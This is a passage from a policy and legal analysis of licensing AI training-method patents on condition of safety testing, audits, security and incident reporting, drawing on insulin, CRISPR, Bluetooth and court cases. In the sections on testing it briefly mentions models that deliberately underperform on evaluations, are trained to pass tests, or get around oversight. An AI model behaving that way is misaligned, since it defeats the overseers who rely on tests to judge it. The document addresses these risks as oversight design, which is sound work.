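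Monsanto gave up little by agreeing. It had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise sterile seeds, and gene drives are ill suited to a business that sells new seed each season. AI developers might likewise readily accept a licensing body's bans on uses they never planned, such as designing biological weapons. Such a ban would not require them to find out whether their models could help others design those weapons.

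The bans also have limited reach. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR to edit the embryos of twin girls. No patent licence had stopped him, though a Chinese criminal court sent him to prison the following year. Also in 2018, the European Patent Office revoked one of the Broad Institute's main CRISPR patents because of a mistake over its filing date. Companies have also looked for substitutes. In 2017, the biotechnology firm Inscripta released a different DNA-cutting enzyme that researchers could use free of charge.

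The restrictions will probably last until the patents expire in the 2030s. Public law already restricts some of the same uses. Many countries ban the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and since 2015 the US Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications for such treatments.

### Whether a patent owner should set the rules

The Monsanto deal prompted a debate about the "ethical license". *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) suggested that patent owners could use such licences to restrict controversial applications of a new technology while society decides what to do about it. Patent owners can act quickly, understand the technology, and can sue licensees who break the terms.

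The main objection is that nobody elected the patent owner. *Fair Governance of Biotechnology* (De Graeff et al., 2018) raises this objection, treating ethical licensing as a form of private governance and examining whether its procedures are fair. The Broad Institute's view of tobacco may be popular, but tobacco farmers had no vote on it and have nowhere to appeal. Another owner could use the same power to forbid something that most people want, such as research on contraception.

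Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx (2021), in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, added that the system is voluntary and may be unstable. One owner may forbid a use that another allows, and an owner can change its mind or sell its patents. They also raised the concern that a company may come to see an ethical limit as just another commercial term to negotiate.

A defender could reply that an owner cannot avoid making a choice. If the Broad Institute had licensed CRISPR for every purpose, including gene drives, that would also have been an ethical decision, and no more democratic. A legislature that disliked a ban could also override it by law, for instance by requiring the owner to grant licences. These replies make a reasonable case for temporary restrictions, but they are weaker if the legislature never addresses the question and the owner's policy becomes permanent.

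In *Nature* in 2018, Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of patent politics, proposed instead that governments use the patent system to control gene editing, with advice from a committee. Public officials would be accountable for the restrictions. Feeney and her co-authors thought this would be more legitimate than private licensing, but worried that it might be slower and still not fully democratic, particularly for people in other countries.

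The proposed licensing body falls between these two models. Its government sponsor could give it a public purpose, which the Broad Institute lacks, but its independence from government would weaken its claim to speak for the public. A legislature could reduce this problem by writing a charter that lists the dangers licences may address and lets the body choose the tests.

How much this matters depends on the term. Few people would have objected to the University of Toronto's requirement that a vial of insulin match the strength on its label, because buyers and honest manufacturers wanted the same thing. The ban on tobacco rests on a moral and political judgment that some people reject. An AI licence that required a developer to protect its model's files against theft would be closer to the insulin requirement. A licence that specified which political opinions a model must avoid would be far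 more contentious, and the body should leave such questions to elected politicians.

### What carries over to AI

The table sets out the main features of the three cases.

| | Insulin | Recombinant DNA | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent owner or manager | University of Toronto; Medical Research Council in Britain | Stanford, which shared the income with the University of California | Broad Institute and its partners |
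| Safety term | Submit insulin for testing | Follow the NIH containment standards, perhaps only through "efforts" | Avoid listed uses |
| Who checked | The owners' laboratories and scientists | No agency agreed to do it | The owner, helped by the visibility of some products |
| How long it lasted | Until 1941 in the United States; a few years in Britain | 1981 to 1997 | 2016 until the patents expire |
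| Public law | Permits in Britain from 1925; batch certification in the United States from 1941 | No special statute; existing agencies divided the work | Partial, mainly on human embryos |

These owners all had something that companies could not easily replace. Diabetics needed insulin, and companies had no comparable way to make human proteins in bacteria without the Cohen-Boyer technique. Few AI training methods are as hard to replace. The owners also licensed mainly physical products, which a laboratory could sample or an inspector could find in a shop. A developer, however, can use a patented training method inside its own data centre, and customers may see no sign of it in the finished model.

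Insulin was also unusually easy to test. A sample was a good guide to the strength of the whole batch, and that strength did not depend on who used the insulin. An AI model may behave well in a test but badly when a user gives it different instructions or connects it to new tools. The body would therefore need to specify its tests far more carefully than Toronto did, and repeat them whenever a developer changed the model.

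The recombinant DNA licences also governed work done with the patented technique, and people feared the organisms that this work might create. The danger of an AI model usually has little to do with the patented method. A method that cuts training costs by a third could help produce a harmless translation program or a model that can attack computer networks. An AI licence that copied Stanford's condition might regulate how a developer applied the training method but not the finished model. To address the danger, the licence would also have to cover what happens after training, including testing, release and later changes to the model.

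## What a safety licence for AI would require

European and Californian rules already contain many of the duties that a safety licence would need. The licensing body could copy their reporting deadlines and security measures. It could also require every licensee to meet a single pass mark on safety tests, which those rules do not require.

### The rules developers already follow

The most detailed source of duties is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces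 in *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to BillTrack50.

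The law therefore gives legal force to companies' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A licence could also bar a developer from weakening its framework for licensed models without the body's consent. Anyone could check this by comparing the published versions.

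### Checkable duties and broad promises

Under the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can probably convince themselves they are not doing evil. A promise to develop AI responsibly would have the same weakness. A duty to report a theft within five days is much easier to judge, because an outsider only has to compare two dates.

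Broad promises can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when drafting the licence. A developer that only has to run a list of tests might run them carelessly, or train its model to pass them. The EU code uses many broad terms for this reason, such as "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" evaluations. These terms suit a regulator, which can publish guidance and question a company about its choices, but a licensing body would have to persuade a judge that its reading of them was correct.

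The body should therefore license the method on condition that developers meet duties a third party can check. It could still ask each developer for a signed explanation of why its model is safe enough to release, as the EU code does. An auditor may not be able to tell whether the explanation is right, but can check whether it contradicts the test results.

### A draft licence

Suppose a developer wants to use the training method from the earlier example, which cuts computing costs by a third. It might agree to the following terms:

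| Clause | What the developer agrees to | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The company and its subsidiaries sign. The duties cover every model above a set level of ability that they train with the method or build from such a model | A register of training runs, which an auditor compares with computing records |
| Internal use | Run the body's tests before anyone outside the development and testing teams uses the model | Dated test logs, with a digital fingerprint of the model file |
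| Release | Repeat the tests on the final version, with an outside evaluator | A report that the evaluator sends straight to the body, and a matching fingerprint on the released model |
| Security | Encrypt the weights, limit access to them and record every copy | The record of copies, and the results of a simulated break-in |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Dated reports, which an auditor compares with internal logs |
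| Audit | Admit an outside auditor every year | The auditor's report |
| Customers | Forbid dangerous uses, and pass the testing and reporting duties to anyone who receives the weights | Customer contracts, and records of accounts closed for misuse |
| Improvements | License essential improvements to other licensees | Patent filings, and a signed annual list of improvements |
| Fee | Pay the same modest sum as every other licensee | Payment records |
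| Suspension | Accept suspension for releasing an untested model, falsifying results, refusing an auditor or failing to fix a fault in time | The release date, the auditor's findings and the body's dated notices |

### Which models the licence covers

The company has to sign the licence, because a model cannot owe duties, but the duties should apply to particular models. A company-wide testing duty would cover models that gained nothing from the licensed method, and the developer would want much more in return. But if the licence covered only models trained directly with the method, a developer could use one of them to generate training data for another and release the second model untested. The draft therefore includes models built from a licensed one. A new product that connects an old model to extra tools would also need a fresh test.

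The licence also needs a threshold, so that a small translation model does not face the same tests as a frontier one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the existing thresholds as 10²⁵ computing operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. If the licensed method works by reducing the number of operations, it would distort these measures. For example, a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might need only 0.8 × 10²⁶, and would fall below California's threshold with the same abilities.

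The body could lower the threshold by a third to compensate, but a quick screening test of the model's abilities would be more reliable. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and similarly warned that hundreds of models might exceed the EU threshold within a few years.

### Tests before internal use and release

The EU code requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the market, with lighter tests during development. The assessment must consider four risks in particular:

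- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A licence could copy this list but require the full tests before internal use as well. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers see it, for example to write the code for its successor. SB 53 partly covers this period. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the developer decides what to test and when.

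A common pass mark would add even more, because the EU code lets each company define how much risk it will accept and the Californian law lets it choose its own thresholds. One company could therefore release its model after a test result that led another to hold back. The licensing body could instead rule that a model able to break into a well-defended network without human help may go only to vetted customers. It might set such a mark too high or too low, so a failed test should normally lead to extra safeguards instead of a permanent ban.

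Under the EU code, independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The licensing body could make that second exemption harder to claim by keeping a list of approved evaluators. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. It also requires companies to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to report at least five random samples from each test.

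The fingerprint in the draft is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if the file changes. Without it, a developer could test one version and release another. A fingerprint would not show whether a model had deliberately underperformed, so evaluators would also need to read the full records of what it did.

### Security, incidents and audits

The licence could copy most of its security terms from the EU code. Under the code, a company should protect its models at least against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The code's measures include a register of every device that stores the weights and background checks on staff who can access them. These duties don't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A licence could add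 protection against hackers working for a foreign government, but at a much higher cost.

The body could also easily copy existing deadlines for incident reports. The EU code gives a company two days to report after it learns that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A developer could send the same report to the regulators and the body.

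The body could also ask for reports of near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened. These would probably be more common than disasters, so the body could learn from them sooner. To encourage such reports, the licence could copy the EU code's statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and extend it to near misses.

A compulsory annual audit would go further than current law. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it does not require a general audit. In September 2026, California created a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The registry need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major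 AI Laws*.

*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. If the bill passes, the licensing body could accept reports from those auditors. Until then, it should choose and pay the auditors itself, because an auditor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient.

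### Customers, improvements and grounds for suspension

Customers who use a model on the developer's servers need only accept a ban on dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, because the developer can close their accounts. Customers who receive the weights should also agree to test their versions and report incidents.

The clause on improvements is a grant-back and should be narrow. The draft covers only improvements that other licensees cannot reasonably avoid if they want to use the method. A developer that invented a better way to filter training data could keep it. Patent filings would reveal some essential improvements, but a developer could easily leave a secret one off its annual list.

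The fee should not depend on how many models a developer submits for testing, since that would give the developer a reason to declare fewer.

The body should be able to suspend a developer's licence for releasing a model that failed a test, but not for the failure itself. The developer could have 30 days to correct lesser faults, such as an incomplete register. Bluetooth SIG, the industry association behind the short-range radio standard, gives its members much longer. Its *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024) lets staff ask the board to suspend a member that has not proposed a fix within 75 days, or has not completed an approved one within 165 days of the first notice.

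### How the standards would change

Safety tests for AI go out of date quickly, and the licence could deal with this in three ways.

A licence with fixed text lists every test, and the list stays the same until the licence ends, so the developer knows its costs before it signs. But the developer may have to keep paying for tests that no longer reveal anything, unless the body agrees to drop them. Short licences limit this problem, though a developer may hesitate to build its training system around a method that it could lose after a year.

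The licence refers to a dated version of an outside standard, such as the EU code. A developer that already follows the code can use the same tests and reports for both, and has some assurance that the body did not invent the rules to suit itself. But if the EU revises its code and the licence still names the old version, the developer must satisfy both versions. The EU chapter's lead drafters recommended a review about every two years, with immediate updates only in rare emergencies.

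The licence requires the developer to follow each new version of the safety tests when it appears. Every licensee then faces a new test at the same time, so a careful company does not lose business to a rival with an older licence. But the developer agrees to costs it cannot predict, and a future board could use new tests to punish a company it disliked.

Bluetooth's rules suggest a way to reduce this danger. Its association can change the compliance requirements, but a member that leaves within three weeks of hearing about a new specification doesn't have to license its patents for it and keeps its rights under earlier ones. An AI licence could similarly let a developer refuse an update and leave, while keeping the models it had already trained and tested. The licence could also provide six months' notice of ordinary changes and cap the extra cost. An emergency test might be exempt from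 the cap, but only if an independent panel agreed that the danger was urgent.

### How Bluetooth ties testing to a patent licence

Bluetooth shows that a patent licence can depend on passing tests. Under Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016), members license one another the patents needed for Bluetooth, without royalties. The licence covers only the parts of a product that follow the specification and have completed the qualification process. Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member* adds that a member must comply with this agreement even if it sells the product without the Bluetooth name.

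The association sets out the process in Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification Program Reference Document* (2025):

1. The company gives the product's name, model number and description.
2. It identifies the Bluetooth design inside. If it reuses an approved design unchanged, it can skip the tests. For a new design, it lists the features, and the association's software checks that the list is consistent.
3. If the design needs testing, the software produces a test plan. An accredited laboratory must run certain tests, including the radio ones, but the company can run many others itself.
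4. The company pays any administrative fee that applies.
5. It submits its test reports and signs a declaration that they are accurate.
6. The association reviews the documents, usually within one business day, and adds the product to its database. A company can appeal against a rejection within 30 days.

The company must also keep its records for at least a year after it stops selling the product and show them to the association on request. If a test turns out to be faulty, the association can waive it for every affected member. An AI body should also waive faulty tests for every affected developer, so that a large one cannot negotiate a private exemption.

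Bluetooth tests mostly check whether a device follows a technical specification, which is much easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous. Companies also want their headphones to work with other companies' phones, so they have a commercial reason to pass.

The permission would need a different design for AI. A developer must train a model before anyone can test it, and releasing the finished model probably does not use a patented training method again. If the licence permitted the method only for models that passed their tests, the developer would not know during training whether that training was lawful. The body could instead license one training run at a time, and permit the next only after the developer had shown the test results for the last model.

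### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Among existing licences for AI models, behavioural-use licences are the closest to a safety licence. Contractor and colleagues gave them an early legal framework and belonged to the initiative behind Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). They wrote sample clauses by turning ethical guidelines and known weaknesses into restrictions. For example, a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States performed badly elsewhere, so the sample licence forbade its use outside that region.

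Later licences mostly forbid harmful uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues ran an online licence generator, which people used to create more than 300 licences in 14 months (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025). Each licence contained ten compulsory clauses, including bans on deception and malware, and users could choose from 15 optional ones. Like CAITE's terms, these restrictions do not require a developer to test its model.

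Adoption of these licences rose quickly from almost nothing. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that 0.54 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had an OpenRAIL licence in September 2022. By January 2024, RAIL was the second most common type of licence on the site, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). McDuff and colleagues found licences of this kind on 12.1 per cent of models in May 2025, and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. They cite an earlier share of more than 20 per cent for licences of this kind, so that share may have fallen even as the number of licences grew.

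Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy. These include policies that companies such as Meta and Google wrote for their own models.

Few restrictions survive when somebody builds on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only 4.2 per cent of the links from a model with a use-restricting licence led to an application with the same type of licence. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the restrictions. The study looked at licence labels, so some of these applications may still have obeyed the original terms, but their users would not have known about those terms.

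Enforcement is also rare. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence, and that the company later said the rights holder had requested the removals. A website can therefore enforce a licence quickly without a lawsuit, although removing political material is an awkward precedent for a safety body.

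The UK government has considered a restricted licence for its own AI code. Officials published the code for Red Box, a tool that summarises documents for policymakers, and a company repackaged it and sold it back to the government. Laura Gilbert, who had run the government's AI incubator, told The Stack in early 2025 that a working group was designing a licence with counterparts abroad, including Canada's Vector Institute. The licence would let anyone examine and experiment with the code, but would limit free reuse mainly to the public and charitable sectors. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, replied that a project with such limits could not be called open source.

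The British licence was meant to earn money for taxpayers, but a government could add safety duties to a similar licence. It would not need to buy anything, because it already owns the code. However, frontier developers have little use for a tool like Red Box.

### Large laboratories, start-ups and open-weight developers

The same licence would affect developers very differently. Suppose its tests, audits and security measures cost $5 million a year. A large laboratory that spends $300 million on training would save $100 million with the method, so the $5 million would hardly matter. It probably has a safety team and already does much of the work for the EU and California. Its main concern would be delay, since 20 business days of outside testing could let a competitor release first.

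A start-up that spends $3 million on training would save only $1 million, and would refuse the same terms. The EU code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask regulators for help with outside evaluation. Most of SB 53's framework duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A licensing body should be careful about copying a revenue threshold, because its own method would make powerful models cheaper for small companies to train. It could instead exempt weak models, whoever made them, and pay the evaluator when a start-up trains a powerful model.

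Several clauses would make little sense for an open-weight developer once it has published a model for anyone to download. It cannot keep public weights secure, and it may never hear about an incident on somebody else's computer. Chae and colleagues note that such developers often have no practical way to monitor later users, and that common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant broad rights that leave no room for restrictions on use. The developer would need a different licence to pass on the body's terms, and judging by the StarCoder figures, most people who built on the model would probably drop those terms.

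If the body held the developer responsible for everything strangers did with the model, it would in effect ban open release. It could instead require a stricter test before release. Evaluators would try to remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, as a malicious user might, and the developer could publish the weights only if the altered model still passed. A company that kept its weights private could pass with a more dangerous model. Open-weight developers might consider this unfair, but they could not withdraw access later.

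## Detecting breaches and enforcing the licence

A licensee might break its safety commitments, for example by releasing an untested model, or an outsider might use the body's method without a licence. The licence lets the body demand records from a licensee and send in an auditor. To act against an outsider, the body would have to find evidence some other way and then sue. A frontier developer can usually release several models before a lawsuit ends, so the body should rely on the courts as little as possible.

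### How the body would learn of a breach

Owners can only police uses they can see, which is a practical objection to both activist patents and the licensing body. A patent on a form of learning is almost worthless if a developer trains its models that way and never says so. A company has to show its applications to customers but can keep its training methods secret, and the inventions that matter most for safety tend to be methods.

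The objection is weaker for some inventions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can see how many layers the model has and how they connect, so a patent on an architecture is fairly easy to police. A method that only changes how a computer adjusts the parameters during training may not be detectable in the finished weights. For such methods, the body would depend on indirect signs, such as research papers, public code and job advertisements. Between two equally useful methods, it should buy the one whose use is easier to detect.

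Even visible misuse becomes hard to spot once the offender tries to hide it. Judge Callahan (2010) describes an example in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. In September 2005 Blizzard launched detection software and used it to ban most Glider users. MDY then changed Glider so that Blizzard's software caught it only occasionally. MDY's owner wrote that he wanted to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep looking. By September 2008, MDY had sold 120,000 Glider licences. Detection was easier for Blizzard than it would be for the licensing body, because every player connected to Blizzard's servers, whereas a developer can train a model without contacting the licensing body.

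The draft licence lets an auditor compare a licensee's training runs with computing records. A licensee could hide a run by renting computers from another company, so the licence should also require licensees to let their cloud providers confirm how much computing each licensee bought. The body can detect some breaches without an audit, such as when a developer announces a model and the body has received no evaluator's report. It would know about that breach the same day. Falsified results could stay hidden until the annual audit, or permanently.

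Employees would often be the first to know about a breach, but the law only partly protects those who report one. California's SB 53 stops developers from punishing certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law mentions reports to a private licensing body. The licence should therefore make developers promise not to punish employees who report to the body, and release those employees from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them. Employees of unlicensed developers would not have these protections.

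A US court can order an outsider to reveal how it trains its models, but only after the licensing body has sued, which requires reasonable grounds. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Invamed* (2000), the owners of patents on a process for making a drug could not tell from the finished product whether rivals used that process. They asked the rivals, who refused to say, and then sued. When the rivals' documents showed no infringement, the owners dropped the case. The Federal Circuit declined to penalise the owners, because they had tried to find out before suing. The licensing body could likewise write to a developer it suspected, and sue if it got no useful answer.

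US courts can also make an accused company prove that it did not use a patented manufacturing process, if its product probably came from that process and the patent owner has made a reasonable effort to find out which process was used. But under *Bayer v. Housey*, a file of model weights would probably not count as a product for this purpose. European patents may be easier to police, because a French court can authorise a surprise search of a suspected infringer's premises and Europe's Unified Patent Court can issue similar orders.

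### When a broken promise is also an infringement

Once the body can prove that a licensee broke a term, the remedy depends on whether the term was a condition or a covenant. As Google explains, a contract claim normally brings only enough money to put the owner where it would have been had the other side kept its promise. A court will order the other side to keep the promise only if money is not enough. A copyright owner can instead claim up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work, or its own losses plus the infringer's profits, and can ask the court to block further use.

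In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008) treated the terms of a free software licence as conditions. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Anyone could change and distribute the code, "provided that" they marked their changes and met other terms. A company that sold competing software used some of the files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes. A lower court saw this as a breach of contract at most. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because "provided that" usually signals a condition under California law and the terms benefited Jacobsen by leading new users back to his project.

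The court also accepted that an owner may reasonably want something other than money in return for a licence. It wrote that such terms "might well be rendered meaningless" without injunctions, because nobody could calculate the damages. This would help a licensing body, which also asks for conduct instead of a fee. But the ruling did not give Jacobsen an injunction. The lower court refused one again in 2009, and the two sides settled in 2010.

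The Ninth Circuit was stricter in the Glider case. World of Warcraft's terms banned bots, and Blizzard argued that players who used one infringed its copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory. Judge Callahan held that the ban was a covenant, because nothing in the terms made the licence depend on it and Delaware law, which governed the agreement, treats unclear terms as covenants.

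The court also held that breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the condition is connected to something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing the work (quoted in Sookman, 2010, *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case*). Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in a licence condition (quoted in Terekhov, 2010, *MDY v. BLIZZARD*).

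Only some terms of the draft safety licence would meet this requirement. If the body owned the copyright in some training software, a ban on distributing a modified version before testing it would have the necessary link, because distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A duty to report incidents or admit an auditor would probably be only a covenant, however carefully the body worded it.

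Courts might not apply the same test to patents, but they do let patent owners limit the scope of a licence. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer licensed to make amplifiers for home use infringed the patents by knowingly selling some for use in cinemas. The plan to license one training run at a time would probably fit this rule, so a developer that began a second run without submitting its test results would be infringing the patent.

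Other terms in the agreement can also affect whether a court treats a duty as a condition or a covenant. Google cites a dispute between Sun Microsystems and Microsoft in which the court found a covenant, partly because the agreement gave Microsoft time to correct a breach. The draft licence's 30-day period for fixing lesser faults could have the same effect. The body should limit that period to duties it is content to enforce as promises, and put the conditions in the same sentence as the permission.

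### Why an injunction would be hard to get

An injunction would be the body's best remedy against an outsider, since it wants developers to accept safety duties and has much less use for their money. The Federal Circuit used to grant injunctions almost automatically once an owner had proved infringement. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which WIPO reproduces. An owner must now show four things:

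1. It has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired.
2. Money would not compensate it adequately.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

MercExchange licensed its patents and did not use them in a business of its own. The Court refused to rule out injunctions for such owners, noting that university researchers and independent inventors may reasonably prefer to license their work. But Justice Kennedy, joined by three other justices, warned about firms that use patents mainly to collect fees. He wrote that damages may be enough when the invention is a small part of a product and the owner threatens an injunction only to gain bargaining power.

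Companies that make products still win most of the injunctions they ask for. Patent Progress' *DOJ Misses the Mark on Injunctions* (2025) puts their success rate at 86.5 per cent. Owners that only license, as the body would, have found injunctions much harder to win.

The US government has tried to help these owners. In 2025, the Justice Department and the patent office supported the possibility of an injunction in Radian Memory Systems' case against Samsung. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the agencies argued that irreparable harm was likely because each patent is unique and a fair royalty is very hard to calculate. RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government’s Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025) reports that Radian withdrew its request for an injunction before the judge ruled on it.

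In February 2026, the Justice Department (2026) and the patent office filed a second statement, in a case between Collision Communications and Samsung. They wrote that courts should not automatically deny injunctions to owners that do not use their patents, but took no position on whether Collision should get one. They have also filed a brief in favour of import bans at the International Trade Commission, although such a ban would not stop a model delivered over the internet.

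A jury awarded Collision $445 million in October 2025, but Judge Rodney Gilstrap refused the injunction on 17 May 2026. Rich (2026) reports that Collision proved the first two points, partly because it had lost a potential customer for its technology in competition with Samsung's own designers. It failed on the other two because it offered general principles where the judge wanted facts. Crouch (2026), in *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*, stresses that the judge rejected the view that owners who do not use their patents can never show irreparable harm. Rich is more pessimistic and expects such injunctions to be nearly impossible to get unless the government supports the owner. A government-sponsored body might have that support, but Collision had some of it and still did not get an injunction.

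Collision's case at trial also counted against it. It had argued that its technology was central to Samsung's phones and that Samsung had no good alternative. This raised the damages, but made it difficult to claim later that Samsung could easily stop using the technology. A licensing body would face the same problem, because the methods that give it the most influence are the ones developers find hardest to replace, and a ban on using them would cause the most hardship.

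The body could make a stronger public interest argument than most patent owners, because its licence would require safety tests. But the first point requires an injury to the body itself, and danger to the public is not such an injury. The body might argue that licensees will stop keeping their commitments if outsiders use the method freely, and that money would not restore the scheme.

A judge would also consider the effect on the developer's customers. Samsung warned that an injunction would "wipe out over a quarter of the U.S. smartphone market", according to RPX's *Spotlight Drawn to the “Ongoing-Violations Doctrine”* (2026). An order to withdraw a popular AI model could disrupt millions of people's work. The body should ask for a narrower order, such as one that forbids the developer to train its next model with the method but leaves existing models in use.

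### How much money the body could recover

If the court refuses an injunction, the outsider can in practice keep using the method and pay for it, though the damages can be enormous. Law360's *Apple Hit With Historic $5.7B Patent Verdict* reports that a California jury ordered Apple to pay $5.7 billion over two patents on vibration technology, the largest patent verdict in US history.

A licensing body might get far less. An owner that sells no products usually receives a reasonable royalty, the price the two sides would have agreed before the infringement began. The body would charge its licensees very little, and an outsider would cite those licences as evidence that the royalty should be low. The body could respond by publishing a high price for using the method without safety duties. But a rich developer might pay it, and a judge might take the existence of a price as proof that money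 is adequate compensation.

The body would also have to sue promptly. Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Avoids $175 Million Verdict Due to Patent Owner's Delay* (2026) describes a patent owner that knew about Verizon's infringement by early 2017 but waited until July 2023 to sue. The judge ruled that the owner had given up its right to sue.

### Sales, misuse and government work

Even an owner with a valid patent and proof of infringement can lose because of how it sold or licensed the invention. Under the rule of exhaustion, an owner loses its patent rights over an item once somebody sells it with the owner's permission. In *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008), LG had licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used LG's patents. Computer makers bought the chips and combined them with other parts without a licence from LG. The Supreme Court held that LG could not sue the computer makers, even over patents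 on methods, because Intel had LG's permission to sell the chips.

A written restriction does not change this. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to refill or resell them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Court held that Lexmark might be able to enforce that promise under contract law but could not sue for patent infringement.

If a licensee sold software that carried out the patented training method, its customers could probably use the method without accepting any safety duties. The body should forbid such sales, or allow them only to other licensees. A sale that breaks the terms of the licence is unauthorised, so the body could still enforce the patent against the buyer. Letting customers use a model over the internet is safer, because the developer sells no copy.

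Copyright has similar rules for people who own their copy of a program. Callahan explains that the Ninth Circuit treats a user as a licensee rather than an owner if the agreement calls itself a licence, significantly restricts transfers and places notable limits on use. The body's licence could easily meet all three conditions.

The second danger is misuse. In *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942), Suppiger leased its patented machines to food canners on condition that they bought its salt tablets. The Supreme Court would not let Suppiger enforce the patent, because it was using the patent to control the sale of something the patent did not cover. Congress has since narrowed this defence. Refusing to license a patent is not misuse, and requiring customers to buy another product is misuse only if the patent owner has market power.

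Courts apply a similar defence to copyright. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. An appeals court refused to let the company enforce its copyright, even though the defendants had not signed that licence. A single clause of this kind could therefore prevent the licensing body from enforcing its rights against anyone until it removed the clause and the effects had passed.

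A duty to test models trained with the body's method should be fairly safe from a claim of patent misuse. A duty to test every model a company makes, or to stay out of some area of research, is more likely to look like misuse. Duties that outlast the patent are also risky. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to enforce royalties for using an invention after its patent had expired, and a developer could argue that safety duties are a royalty in another form.

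The third limit is that an owner cannot sue a contractor that uses a patented invention for the US government with the government's authorisation or consent. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the United States Code, the owner can only claim compensation from the government, in the Court of Federal Claims. The same law covers copyright. In a standard clause of federal research contracts, the government consents to the use of any US-patented invention in performing the contract. Its consent in contracts to supply goods is usually narrower, covering inventions in the goods themselves or ones that the contractor must use to follow the government's instructions.

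If a laboratory used the body's method without a licence to train a model for the Defense Department under a research contract, the body could not stop it, and would receive compensation from the same government that sponsors it. If the laboratory instead trained a model for the general public and later sold access to the army, the government's consent would probably not cover the original training. It is less clear whether consent would cover a training run partly funded by a defence contract if the laboratory then sold the model commercially.

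A laboratory that had already signed the body's licence might still be bound by its contractual promises, since section 1498 deals with infringement. The licence should state that the safety duties also apply to government work. Alternatively, the sponsoring government could require its contractors to hold a licence. The Defense Department would have to agree to this, and it might not want a private body to delay a military model.

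### Enforcement of the GPL

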